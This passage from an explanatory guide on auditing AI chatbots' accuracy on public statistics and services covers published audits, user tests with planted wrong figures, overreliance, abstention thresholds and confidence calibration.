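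| Full Fact, 2026 | Several leading chatbots | 22, asked daily for ten weeks | Accurate on many questions, with some outdated figures and missing exceptions |

In the general Which? test, experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, then combined the marks. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. Ethical responsibility included whether an answer carried clear warnings, so a correct figure without one could lose points, and ChatGPT's score doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. Meta AI's mistakes included the wrong amount and the wrong timings for flight-delay compensation.

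The money test is more useful here because Which? published the accuracy marks separately. Gemini scored highest at 67%, followed by Copilot at 66%, AI Overviews at 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity, both at 58%. These marks are still averages, and a middling mark could reflect one serious mistake or several small omissions.

The results for individual questions suggest which numbers are hardest to get right. The question about how much the state pension is worth was among the three on which the tools scored best overall. The answer is a single official figure that many websites repeat. None of the tools identified the best savings rates, which many banks set and can change at any time.

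Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, since each question accounts for almost 7% of a tool's total. It matters less for the individual mistakes, because a single outdated tax rate shows that a tool can make that kind of error.

CitizenQuery-UK is a benchmark that Majithia and colleagues built from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website. It contains 22,066 questions with expected answers, but the researchers used only a third of them in their first test. The scores reflect what the models could recall about government services. The researchers plan to add questions for models that can search.

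Another LLM split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that the expected answer supported and the share of expected facts that the reply covered, so it stays low if either share is low.

Suppose the expected answer about a benefit contains ten facts, including the weekly payment. A model's reply makes ten claims and gets only the payment wrong. Nine of its ten claims are correct, and it covers nine of the ten expected facts, so it scores 0.9, which is higher than any model's average. But a user who asked "how much can I claim?" got a wrong answer.

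The averages also hide how uneven the answers were. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, so a minority of very poor answers must have pulled the mean down. Every model showed some version of this pattern. The Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives examples of bad answers. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the date.

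The scoring may have been generous. Replies from Claude 4.5 Haiku, the model with the highest average, contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts. Its score of 0.87 is possible only if, on average, at least 77% of the claims in a reply counted as supported. The expected answers averaged about 500 characters, or perhaps 80 words, which is very little text to support so many claims. But Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the automated judgments with human ones and found only minor differences.

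When the researchers showed the models three example answers, six of the models became less wordy, and five of those six scored lower. Accuracy measured on long replies may therefore not hold for short ones, so a builder who shortens a model's replies to a single figure should test the short version.

Full Fact asked each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which produced about 1,540 replies per chatbot. Because there were so few different questions, the audit is better at detecting changes over time than at estimating an overall error rate. Full Fact's fact checkers marked the replies by hand and found that many were accurate. The recurring problems were outdated information presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. On one occasion, a chatbot failed to give a coherent answer.

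TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story from October 2026 on what appears to be the same report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, so readers should be able to track how new versions perform.

The 11.0% figure for AI Overviews combines three kinds of failure. For 7.0% of claims, Xu and colleagues found no mention in any cited page. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%.

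The researchers could not check social media and video pages, so some of these claims may have had support there. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cited such a page were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Changing weather figures and school closure notices also inflated the total.

A claim can be supported by its cited page and still be wrong for the user, and it can also be true without that support. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%, in data collected two months after the liver-test reports. But if an Overview copied a normal range meant for a different group of patients, that claim would still count as supported.

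The unit of counting also makes a large difference. AI Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This helps explain why rates from different audits seem to conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, counting whole answers, each of which may contain many claims. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a failure rate of 57% on financial questions. Much of the gap between these two figures and the 11.0% for AI Overviews could come from the questions and the method of counting, so comparing them might mislead a buyer into thinking that AI Overviews were far more accurate.

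### Whether newer models do better

CitizenQuery-UK offers the most direct comparison because several generations of OpenAI models answered questions from the same benchmark. Without example answers, the average score rose from 0.786 for ChatGPT 4o to 0.787 for 4.1 and 0.810 for 5.2. Each model answered 500 questions and the scores varied widely, so each average has a standard error of about 0.014 and the improvement could partly be chance.

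The median rose more steadily, from 0.927 to 0.938 and then 0.956, while the spread of scores hardly changed. The typical answer got a little better, but the very poor answers, which matter most for a public service, did not become noticeably rarer.

These models are already old. The Dutch statistics benchmark, from later in 2026, included GPT 6 Sol, which is newer than any OpenAI model in CitizenQuery-UK. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so we can't tell from their scores how much models improved in between. We can't tell from the two Which? tests either. ChatGPT scored 64% overall in the first and 60% in the second, but the questions had changed and the second test covered only money.

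Newer models probably do make fewer mistakes on many of these questions, but even a better model can't produce this year's rate if the system supplies last year's table. A team that changes its model should rerun its own questions before and after the change, which takes much less work once the reference answers exist.

### Rare and local questions

A published average applies to a particular mix of questions and a particular product. Half of the searches in the AI Overviews audit were about sport, and CitizenQuery-UK covers national guidance. Neither average is a good guide to how often answers about a council's parking charges or a small town's unemployment rate are wrong.

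In its general test, Which? found that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights, although both are Google products that run on versions of Gemini.

The way a tool finds its data can matter more than the model. In the Dutch benchmark, which comes closest to a tool for official statistics, GPT 6 Sol scored much lower when it worked from search results than when it was given the right tables. A buyer who saw only the higher score would expect too much of a tool with a weak search system. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare questions, because fewer pages repeat the answer and small places often have similar names or older data.

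Suppose that 270 of the 300 questions in the earlier audit were about large regions and 30 were about small towns, with six wrong answers in each group. The error rate would be 2.2% for the regions and 20% for the towns, a difference hidden by the overall rate of 4%. With only 30 questions, the interval for the towns would be wide, from about 10% to 37%.

Finding no errors in a few local questions isn't very reassuring either. A tool with a true error rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right.

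To fix this, the auditor could test rare questions more heavily than their share of traffic. For example, the auditor could test 150 questions about towns and 150 about regions, publish both error rates, and then weight them by share of traffic to get the overall rate. If towns account for 10% of real questions and the error rates stay the same, the overall rate is 0.1 × 20% plus 0.9 × 2.2%, again about 4%. The larger sample of town questions would narrow the interval for their error rate to roughly 14% to 27%, which is precise enough to justify treating those questions differently.

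## Testing whether users catch a wrong number

An audit measures how often a tool gives wrong figures, but it can't show whether users believe them, because the auditors already know the right answers. To find that out, a builder needs a user test in which people from outside the project use the tool to make decisions. The testers make some of the tool's answers wrong on purpose and count how many people act on those answers.

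### Tasks that end in a decision

Each participant needs a reason to look something up. A short story can provide one, such as "You run a small charity. A training grant is open only to regions where unemployment is above 5%. Should you apply?" The participant's choice then shows whether they relied on the answer. "Find the unemployment rate in Region North" is a poor task because the participant only has to copy a number.

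The planted error has to change that choice for users who believe it. Last year's 4.7% would do so here. The youth rate of 12.9% would lead to the same choice as the correct rate, so a tester who planted it would count misled people as successes. The table below pairs each error with a decision it would change.

**Planted errors for a user test (invented data)**

| Decision | Correct figure | Figure the tool gives | Type of error | Wrong choice |
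|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a grant open to regions above 5%? | 5.2% | 4.7% | Old year | Doesn't apply |
| Request emergency funds meant for regions above 8%? | 5.2% | 12.9% | Wrong row | Requests them |
| Open a job club that needs at least 1,000 unemployed people in the region? | 48 thousand | 48 | Wrong unit | Doesn't open it |
| Alert the council to any rise above 0.6 points? | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | Faulty arithmetic | Sends an alert |

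The planted errors should match the types and sizes of error the audit found, because people are more likely to catch absurd numbers. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students maths problems and an on-screen calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. They counted a student as suspicious of the calculator if the student retyped the sum or entered the right answer instead of the one it gave.

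When the calculator's answers were 15% too high, 21% of those who used it were suspicious of an age of 60 that should have been 52, but only 7% were suspicious of its answer when dividing a tuition bill. When the answers were 120% too high, 61% were suspicious of an age of 114, but only 15% were suspicious of the tuition figure.

Last year's 4.7% is only about 10% below the correct rate, so few people are likely to notice the error. The 12.9% is nearly 150% too high, but someone who doesn't know the usual range of unemployment rates has little more reason to doubt it than the students had to doubt the tuition figure. Students who were better with numbers caught more of the calculator's errors, so the test should include people who are uneasy with numbers.

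Experts miss plausible errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an LLM's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings two points off and 55% of those four points off.

### Right answers and a comparison group

Most of the answers in the test should be right, because someone who sees three obvious mistakes in a row may start checking everything. Users of a tool with a 4% error rate would have little reason to do that. One wrong answer among six is a reasonable compromise. The testers should vary which task contains the error, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy or hard question.

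The testers can also use the correct answers to measure underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, notes that researchers have neglected underreliance although it can do as much harm as overreliance.

Testers should be careful with measures that depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. Suppose users accept 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If half of the answers in the test are wrong, false trust is 40%. If a tenth are wrong, it is about 7%, although users behave the same way. The overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, is 60% in both tests.

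A second group should do the same tasks with a list of documents. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. The researchers gave each of 261 people one of three yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group searched with ten ordinary links. Another also saw an AI overview written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had told the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

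Of the people with the overview, 56.8% answered incorrectly, compared with about 34% of those who had only the links. The misleading overview therefore added about 23 percentage points to the error rate. Without the comparison group, all the errors would have seemed to come from the overview. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, at 5.27 and 5.33 out of 7.

The choice of question affected accuracy more than the overview did. Across all groups, 89.4% of people were right about melatonin and only 32.6% about traction for back pain. If Bink and colleagues had used only one of these questions, they might have seen a very different effect.

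### Recording what people do

The test should mainly measure what the participant decides. Testers can also record whether the person opened a source, asked again or looked elsewhere, and then ask how reliable the tool seemed. Reliability ratings can differ from behaviour in either direction. When the calculator's answers were 15% too high, 20 students acted as if they doubted it on the age problem, but only four of the 120 in that part of the study mentioned any suspicion at the end. In the *EduPanel* test, experts often disagreed with a wrong rating from the LLM but rarely changed their own rating.

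When a task produces a longer piece of work, such as a budget or a travel plan, testers can count how many planted errors remain in the final version. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 77 people, mostly students, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. In one task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 pieces of false information, including wrong admission prices. Each person's score was the share of the 20 false pieces that ended up in their plan.

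Participants also need a reason to care about being right, or they may accept or reject everything. A bonus for correct decisions could help, although it may not make people more suspicious. When LaCour and colleagues offered students the chance to win a gift card for doing well, their maths scores were higher than in the earlier studies, but they were no more likely to question the calculator.

Testers should write down their main measure and their rules for excluding participants before they see any results. They should run the test on a separate copy of the tool, because a member of the public could act on an error planted in the live version. At the end, they should tell participants which answers were wrong.

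### How many people to test

Suppose a builder thinks a redesign will reduce overreliance from 50% to 30% and wants to compare the old version with the new one. Each person sees one wrong answer. A common formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.3. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 90 people per group.

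Smaller improvements require far more people. The builder would need about 385 people per group to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Showing each person several wrong answers helps less than it seems to, because someone who accepts one is likely to accept others, and people may become suspicious after the first.

The group with the document list brings the total to about 270 participants. That group receives no answer to accept or reject, so it has no overreliance rate, and the builder should compare the share of wrong decisions instead. If the builder expects to exclude about one in eight participants for failing attention checks or rushing, it makes sense to recruit around 310.

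### The car comparison

Spatharioti and colleagues' car comparison, run in spring 2023, followed much of this plan. They recruited 90 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) for its length.

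The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two search tools. One used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and answered in sentences without citing sources. The other was an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing.

The first four tasks involved popular cars that GPT-3.5 usually handled well. The fifth was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose it because GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier. The figure was for the right car but the wrong measurement, which is essentially a wrong-row error.

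| | LLM-based search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the 4Runner task | 47% | 93% |
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Average searches per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

On the easy tasks, the LLM halved the time users needed, and the difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance. On the 4Runner task, LLM users were far less accurate. Yet both groups rated the results as highly reliable, with no detectable difference between their ratings. A builder who relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the LLM tool was better.

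The 47% figure also overstates how careful people were. GPT-3.5's answer depended on how they worded the question, and 24 of the 51 people with the LLM tool happened to get correct information. All 24 chose the right car, and all 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong one. Spatharioti and colleagues report that nobody rephrased the question or looked up a car again after a wrong answer.

The overreliance rate was therefore 100%, although with only 27 people the true rate could be as low as about 87%. Most of those who got the error with a single search had pasted in the question as written, while those who got a correct answer tended to rephrase it. Nothing suggests they rephrased it to check the tool.

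These results don't show how often people go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers picked a question that they knew the model got wrong. GPT-3.5 is also very old now, and a current model that can search the web may well give the correct figure for the 4Runner. But the experiment is still useful evidence of how people respond to a plausible wrong number, and the 2026 results from Bink and colleagues suggest that a newer model's fluent answers can still mislead people. The lack of sources may have made checking harder. In a follow-up experiment, coloured highlights on doubtful measurements helped people avoid the mistake.

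Averages can hide this kind of failure. *The Decision to Verify* points out that experiments often find similar average accuracy for LLMs and web search, even though people do badly when the LLM is wrong. If the 4Runner task had been one of 100 tasks and the others had been easy, the LLM group would have averaged about 95%, still slightly ahead of ordinary search.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant

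Participants in the car study encountered one planned error and didn't find out about it until the experiment was over, if at all. Someone who uses a public tool every week might encounter many errors and gradually become more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In their third experiment, students answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an LLM. The researchers had told the LLM which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as it could, whether or not the answer was true. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer with every student, on a question the student had already answered correctly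 and confidently.

**Students who accepted the wrong answer in the fifth discussion**

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much warier of the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row seemed to do little to make them warier. The bad assistant persuaded 48% of them and the good one 38%, but that gap could easily be chance (p = .351), so it doesn't suggest that people prefer a bad assistant.

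An earlier experiment in the same paper may be closer to looking up a statistic, because each student felt unsure about the fifth question. Without feedback, 90% accepted the answer from the assistant that had been right and 89% accepted it from the one that had been wrong. Students still seem to have had some sense that the second assistant was worse, since they said in the closing survey that it had made more mistakes (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

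These percentages probably don't apply directly to a tool that reports unemployment rates. The participants were psychology students, the questions called for reasoning, and the model's messages were meant to persuade. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues had some students read only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer, which persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% in the full conversations. A bare "5.2%" looks more like the hint. But the students who saw the hints already felt sure of a different answer, unlike most people who look up a rate.

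The finding about feedback is more likely to carry over, since users of a public tool rarely get any. A builder shouldn't count on regular users to discover a tool's weaknesses. Testers should wait until the end of the test to reveal the correct answers, because participants who learn them after each task will be more careful than real users.

### What conversation logs can add

User tests are artificial because participants know they are being studied. Records of real conversations don't have this problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats people had shared online and one of chats ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute.

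In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. This is more scrutiny than the laboratory results might suggest, but much of it came from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five of these replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged the answer in more than 70% of them. An LLM labelled the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many cases it had missed.

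The other 71.3% of replies can't be counted as overreliance, because the logs don't record whether the answers were right. If 40 of 1,000 answers were wrong and users questioned 287, those 287 could include all 40 errors or none of them, so the same log would fit any overreliance rate from 0% to 100%.

Biswas and Lin could count only people who wrote back. Their figures exclude anyone who asks for the unemployment rate, reads "5.2%" and closes the window, which is probably what most people do with a single number. The logs also leave out clicks on sources, checks on other websites and what the person decided afterwards. Someone who confirmed the figure in the statistics office's table would count as having accepted the answer without question.

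Users can visibly check an answer and still miss the error. In one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues found a small group of people who hesitated, asked the chatbot more questions and then adopted its wrong answer. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its mistakes with plausible reasons.

A builder can record more than a public collection contains, including clicks on sources and text that users copy. In the Copenhagen task, people who kept many of the errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. This pattern would help little with a tool that gives a single figure, because careful and careless users would both copy it once. The builder's logs are probably more useful for finding answers that users often dispute, so that auditors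 can check those first.

### How many people a tool misleads

The audit provides the error rate and the user test provides the overreliance rate. Multiplying them by the number of answers gives an estimate of how many people act on a wrong figure, if each answer goes to a different person:

people misled = answers × error rate × overreliance rate

If 4% of a tool's 100,000 answers are wrong and users accept half of the wrong ones, the tool misleads 2,000 people. A tool that gives the same number of answers with an error rate of 2% also misleads 2,000 if users accept every wrong one. A buyer who compared only the error rates would think the second tool was twice as safe.

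The estimate is only as precise as the rates that go into it. If an audit finds 12 errors in 300 answers, the error rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 6.9%. If 45 of 90 people accept a wrong answer in the user test, the range for overreliance is about 40% to 60%. Combining the two low ends gives about 900 people misled, and combining the two high ends gives about 4,100. Both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the builder should still publish a range.

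Doing the calculation separately for each type of error also helps. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,000 wrong answers are plausible figures from the wrong row or year, and users accept 60% of them, so 1,800 people are misled. The other 1,000 contain obvious mistakes, such as "48 people are unemployed", and users accept 20%, so another 200 are misled. If the builder fixes all the obvious mistakes, the error rate falls by a quarter, from 4% to 3%, but the number of people misled falls by only a tenth. The overall overreliance rate rises from 50% to 60%, even though users are as careful as before.

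The same arithmetic applies to people who reject correct answers. Suppose a warning beside every figure reduces overreliance from 50% to 30%. With 4,000 wrong answers, it prevents 800 people from being misled. But if the warning also leads users to reject one more in every 100 of the 96,000 right answers, 960 more people will turn down a correct figure. Most of them may lose only a few minutes or have to make a phone call. But wrongly deciding not to claim a benefit could do someone as much harm as a wrong number would.

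## Deciding when to give a number and when to hold back

A warning beside every figure makes people doubt the right answers along with the wrong ones. A system may do less harm if it withholds only the figures that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this abstention. The system instead offers something else, such as documents, a clarifying question or a referral.

### The possible replies

| Reply | When it fits | Example |
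|---|---|---|
| Give the figure | One published figure answers the question, and the system has probably found it | "What is the unemployment rate in Region North?" |
| Ask which definition the user means | Several readings are likely and have different answers | "How big is the government's debt?" |
| Return documents | The system found relevant sources but can't settle on a figure | "What does unemployment cost the region?" |
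| Refer the user to an official calculator or a person | The answer depends on personal details | "How much can I claim?" |
| Decline | Nobody publishes such a figure | "What is the unemployment rate on my street?" |

Slides from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) show why the debt question needs a follow-up. A chatbot gave a figure of 117.1, but the official figures were 123.256 for gross debt, which is everything a government owes, and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts some of its financial assets. Even a system with perfect data would need to ask which one the user wanted.

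Clarifying questions take up the user's time, so the system shouldn't ask about details that have a sensible default, such as the year and age group for "the unemployment rate". A question is worth asking when the likely meanings of the user's query would lead them to do different things. In the Open Data Institute's example of the small charity's tax deadline, one short question about the charity's legal form could have prevented the mistake.

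### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth, on average,

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the system should answer only if

p > c ÷ (b + c)

For example, a right answer might save someone a 20-minute phone call (b), while a wrong one makes them spend three hours sorting out a rejected form (c). Then c is nine times b, and the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If a wrong answer wastes only as much time as a right one saves, the threshold falls to 50%.

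*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes building the same rule into the tests that developers use to compare models. The instructions would tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is nine points when t is 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports training and testing models with an equivalent scale, in which a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85 at a threshold of 85%. The paper points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

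Abstaining is rarely worth nothing. If it is worth d, the threshold becomes (c + d) ÷ (b + c). Suppose b is 1 and c is 9. If the system gives people a helpful set of documents instead of a number, and that is worth 0.5, the threshold is 95%. If people who get no figure tend to give up and miss a payment, d might be −1, and the threshold is 80%. A service with a good helpline can therefore justify withholding more numbers than one without.

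The service's owner should set b and c with advisers who have seen what happens to people who act on wrong figures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers it impractical for a general test to base penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A team that runs one public service knows much more about all three. The team should also be careful about counting its own savings, such as fewer phone calls, towards b, because part of the benefit would then go to the public body while the mistakes harm users.

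The values can differ by topic, since a wrong tax deadline usually does more harm than a wrong unemployment rate. The system often can't distinguish a curious user from one about to apply for a grant, so it seems sensible to set c for the more serious of the common uses.

A very high threshold can make a model abstain too often. Majithia and colleagues note that such a model leaves people to find the information themselves, which makes it of little use for questions about public services. Some of those people may turn to a general chatbot that answers everything.

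### How rarely models abstain

General chatbots answer nearly every question. In the CitizenQuery-UK test, Majithia and colleagues found that the 11 models abstained on between 0% and 1.4% of questions when they had no example answers to follow. With examples, the highest rate was 1.6%. The software that detected abstentions also mislabelled about one valid answer in 150, so among the rates without examples, only Kimi-K2-Instruct's 1.4% was clearly above that error rate.

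All the questions had answers on gov.uk, so a model with accurate information would rarely have needed to abstain. But every model gave some very poor answers, and withholding those would have helped. Kimi-K2-Instruct abstained most often and still had the lowest average score on the questions it answered.

A builder might tell the model to abstain below a certain confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and thresholds from 0% to 100%. An instruction written for OpenAI's GPT-4o barely worked for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 different wordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

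If the instruction's effect depends this much on the wording and the model, it is safer to have ordinary code compare an estimate of p with the threshold. The team can then change the model without rewriting the rule, although it will have to recheck the estimate.

### Estimating the chance of being right

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. Voss (2026) did this in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* with five models and 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 88.9% to 99.5%, but their accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 76.2%. GPT-4o was the most accurate and the most confident, but its average confidence was about 23 percentage points above its accuracy.

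To decide when to abstain, the builder also needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. Voss measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o scored 52% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81%, so stated confidence isn't always useless. Asking a model afterwards whether its answer was correct generally didn't help.

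Token probabilities provide another estimate. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The probabilities of the digits in "5.2" show how close the model came to writing a different number. However, once a model has selected the youth column, it may give "12.9" a probability close to 1. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Voss cites work by Ramachandran and Sarawagi in which adjusted token probabilities predicted errors in database queries better than the model's own checks did.

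Agreement across repeated runs worked better than models' self-assessments in Voss's tests. If four of five runs give the same figure, the estimated chance that it is right is 80%. Voss also gave a model the same table in four file formats. When all four answers agreed, more than 85% were right, and when fewer than three agreed, fewer than 40% were. On a harder set of 836 questions, the agreement methods had AUROC scores of 78% to 86%, compared with 42% to 77% for self-assessment. The agreement methods need four or five runs per question, which adds to the cost.

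Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time. If the search always returns last year's table, all five runs will give 4.7%. Each run should therefore repeat the whole process, including the search for a table, and ideally use a different wording of the question.

If the figure comes from a database, two further checks need little computation. A program can rerun the saved query and compare the result with the number in the reply, or it can look up the retrieved cell to confirm that it contains the number. If either check fails, the system should withhold the figure. These checks catch miscopied and made-up numbers, but the 12.9% would pass both because the query did return it. In a more demanding check, a second model writes its own query from the user's question without seeing the first query, and the system tests whether both select the same cell.

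The builder has to check these signals against audited questions before treating any of them as a probability. Five matching runs, for example, don't make an answer 100% certain, so the builder has to find out how often answers with that level of agreement are right.

### Testing the estimates

Suppose an auditor asks the system 1,000 questions with known answers, and the system estimates its confidence in each reply. The auditor groups the replies by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

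**A calibration test (invented data)**

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 490 | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 300 | 286 | 95.3% | 0.3 points |
| 85% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 13 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 13, or about 3.2 points. This low average hides the 13-point gap in the group with the lowest confidence, where the decision to abstain matters most, so the auditor should look at the whole table.

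Each group also needs enough answers for a reliable estimate of its accuracy. The Wilson interval for the 300 answers in the middle group runs from about 92% to 97%, so their accuracy is probably above a 90% threshold.

Confidence that is consistently too high is fairly easy to correct. In the example, the system could treat a confidence of 85% as 72%. In Voss's study, standard corrections of this kind cut one model's calibration error from 31.5 points to below 5. But they left its AUROC at 52%, because they changed the numbers without changing how the answers ranked. A system that gives every answer the same corrected confidence of 76% is well calibrated on average, but it can't identify which answers to withhold. Adding information about table size and question complexity raised the AUROC to 62%, still well below what agreement achieved.

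Voss's models are old by now, but studies of newer ones also find problems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random but had well-calibrated confidence.

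*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If this holds for public information, a cutoff based on uncorrected confidence could withhold some well-known national statistics while letting through doubtful ones for small towns. A builder should test calibration separately for the two kinds of question.

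### Fewer answers and fewer errors

A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. In the invented test, answering all 1,000 questions at 92% accuracy produces 80 errors. Answering only the 800 most confident ones raises accuracy to 97% and reduces the errors to 24, but it sends 200 people to documents instead. The system would have given 144 of those people the right figure and 56 a wrong one.

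The table below shows what each policy is worth, counting a right answer as 1 and abstention as 0.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Value if a mistake costs 9 | Value if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 200 | 760 |
| Answer the top 800 | 776 | 24 | 560 | 728 |
| Answer the top 500 | 490 | 10 | 400 | 470 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 9, the threshold is 90%, and answering 800 questions is best. The builder has to apply this threshold to each group of answers separately. The system's overall accuracy is 92%, so a builder who applied the threshold to the average would answer everything and lose most of the value. When the penalty is only 2, the threshold is about 67%, and even the least certain group, at 72%, is worth answering.

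The team should choose the cutoff with one set of questions and check it with another, because a cutoff may look best in one sample partly by chance. It should also check who receives documents instead of a number. If most of the doubtful questions concern small towns, residents of those towns will have to search for answers that residents of large regions get quickly.

### Fetching the figure from an official database

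Abstaining reduces errors by withholding answers, but a better source of numbers can reduce them without lowering coverage. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes an IMF test in which ChatGPT was asked for a table of growth rates for seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. It gave a correct response 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request in one conversation and 17% when they started a new conversation each time. When they loaded the publication into ChatGPT, the rate was 14%, although they tried this only five times. Newer versions may do better, but having the right document available didn't guarantee the right figures.

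Google's DataGemma was an early attempt to solve this problem. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Google's Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from statistics offices and other public bodies. They tested two designs on 101 questions.

In one design, the model wrote its answer and added a query beside each statistic. The system then fetched a figure from Data Commons and displayed it next to the model's own. The model's figures were right 5% of the time for the smaller version and 17% for the larger one, while the Data Commons figures were right about 58% of the time for both. In most of the remaining errors, Data Commons returned a related statistic, often because it had no data for the correct one.

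The other design fetched whole tables before a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the answer. About 99% of the figures in these answers were accurate, but the evaluators checked them against the retrieved tables, so this result mainly shows that the model copied numbers well. Only 24% to 29% of the questions got an answer with figures from Data Commons. The conclusions the model drew from the figures were less reliable, and between 6% and 20% of them were wrong. For example, one top-five list left out a country.

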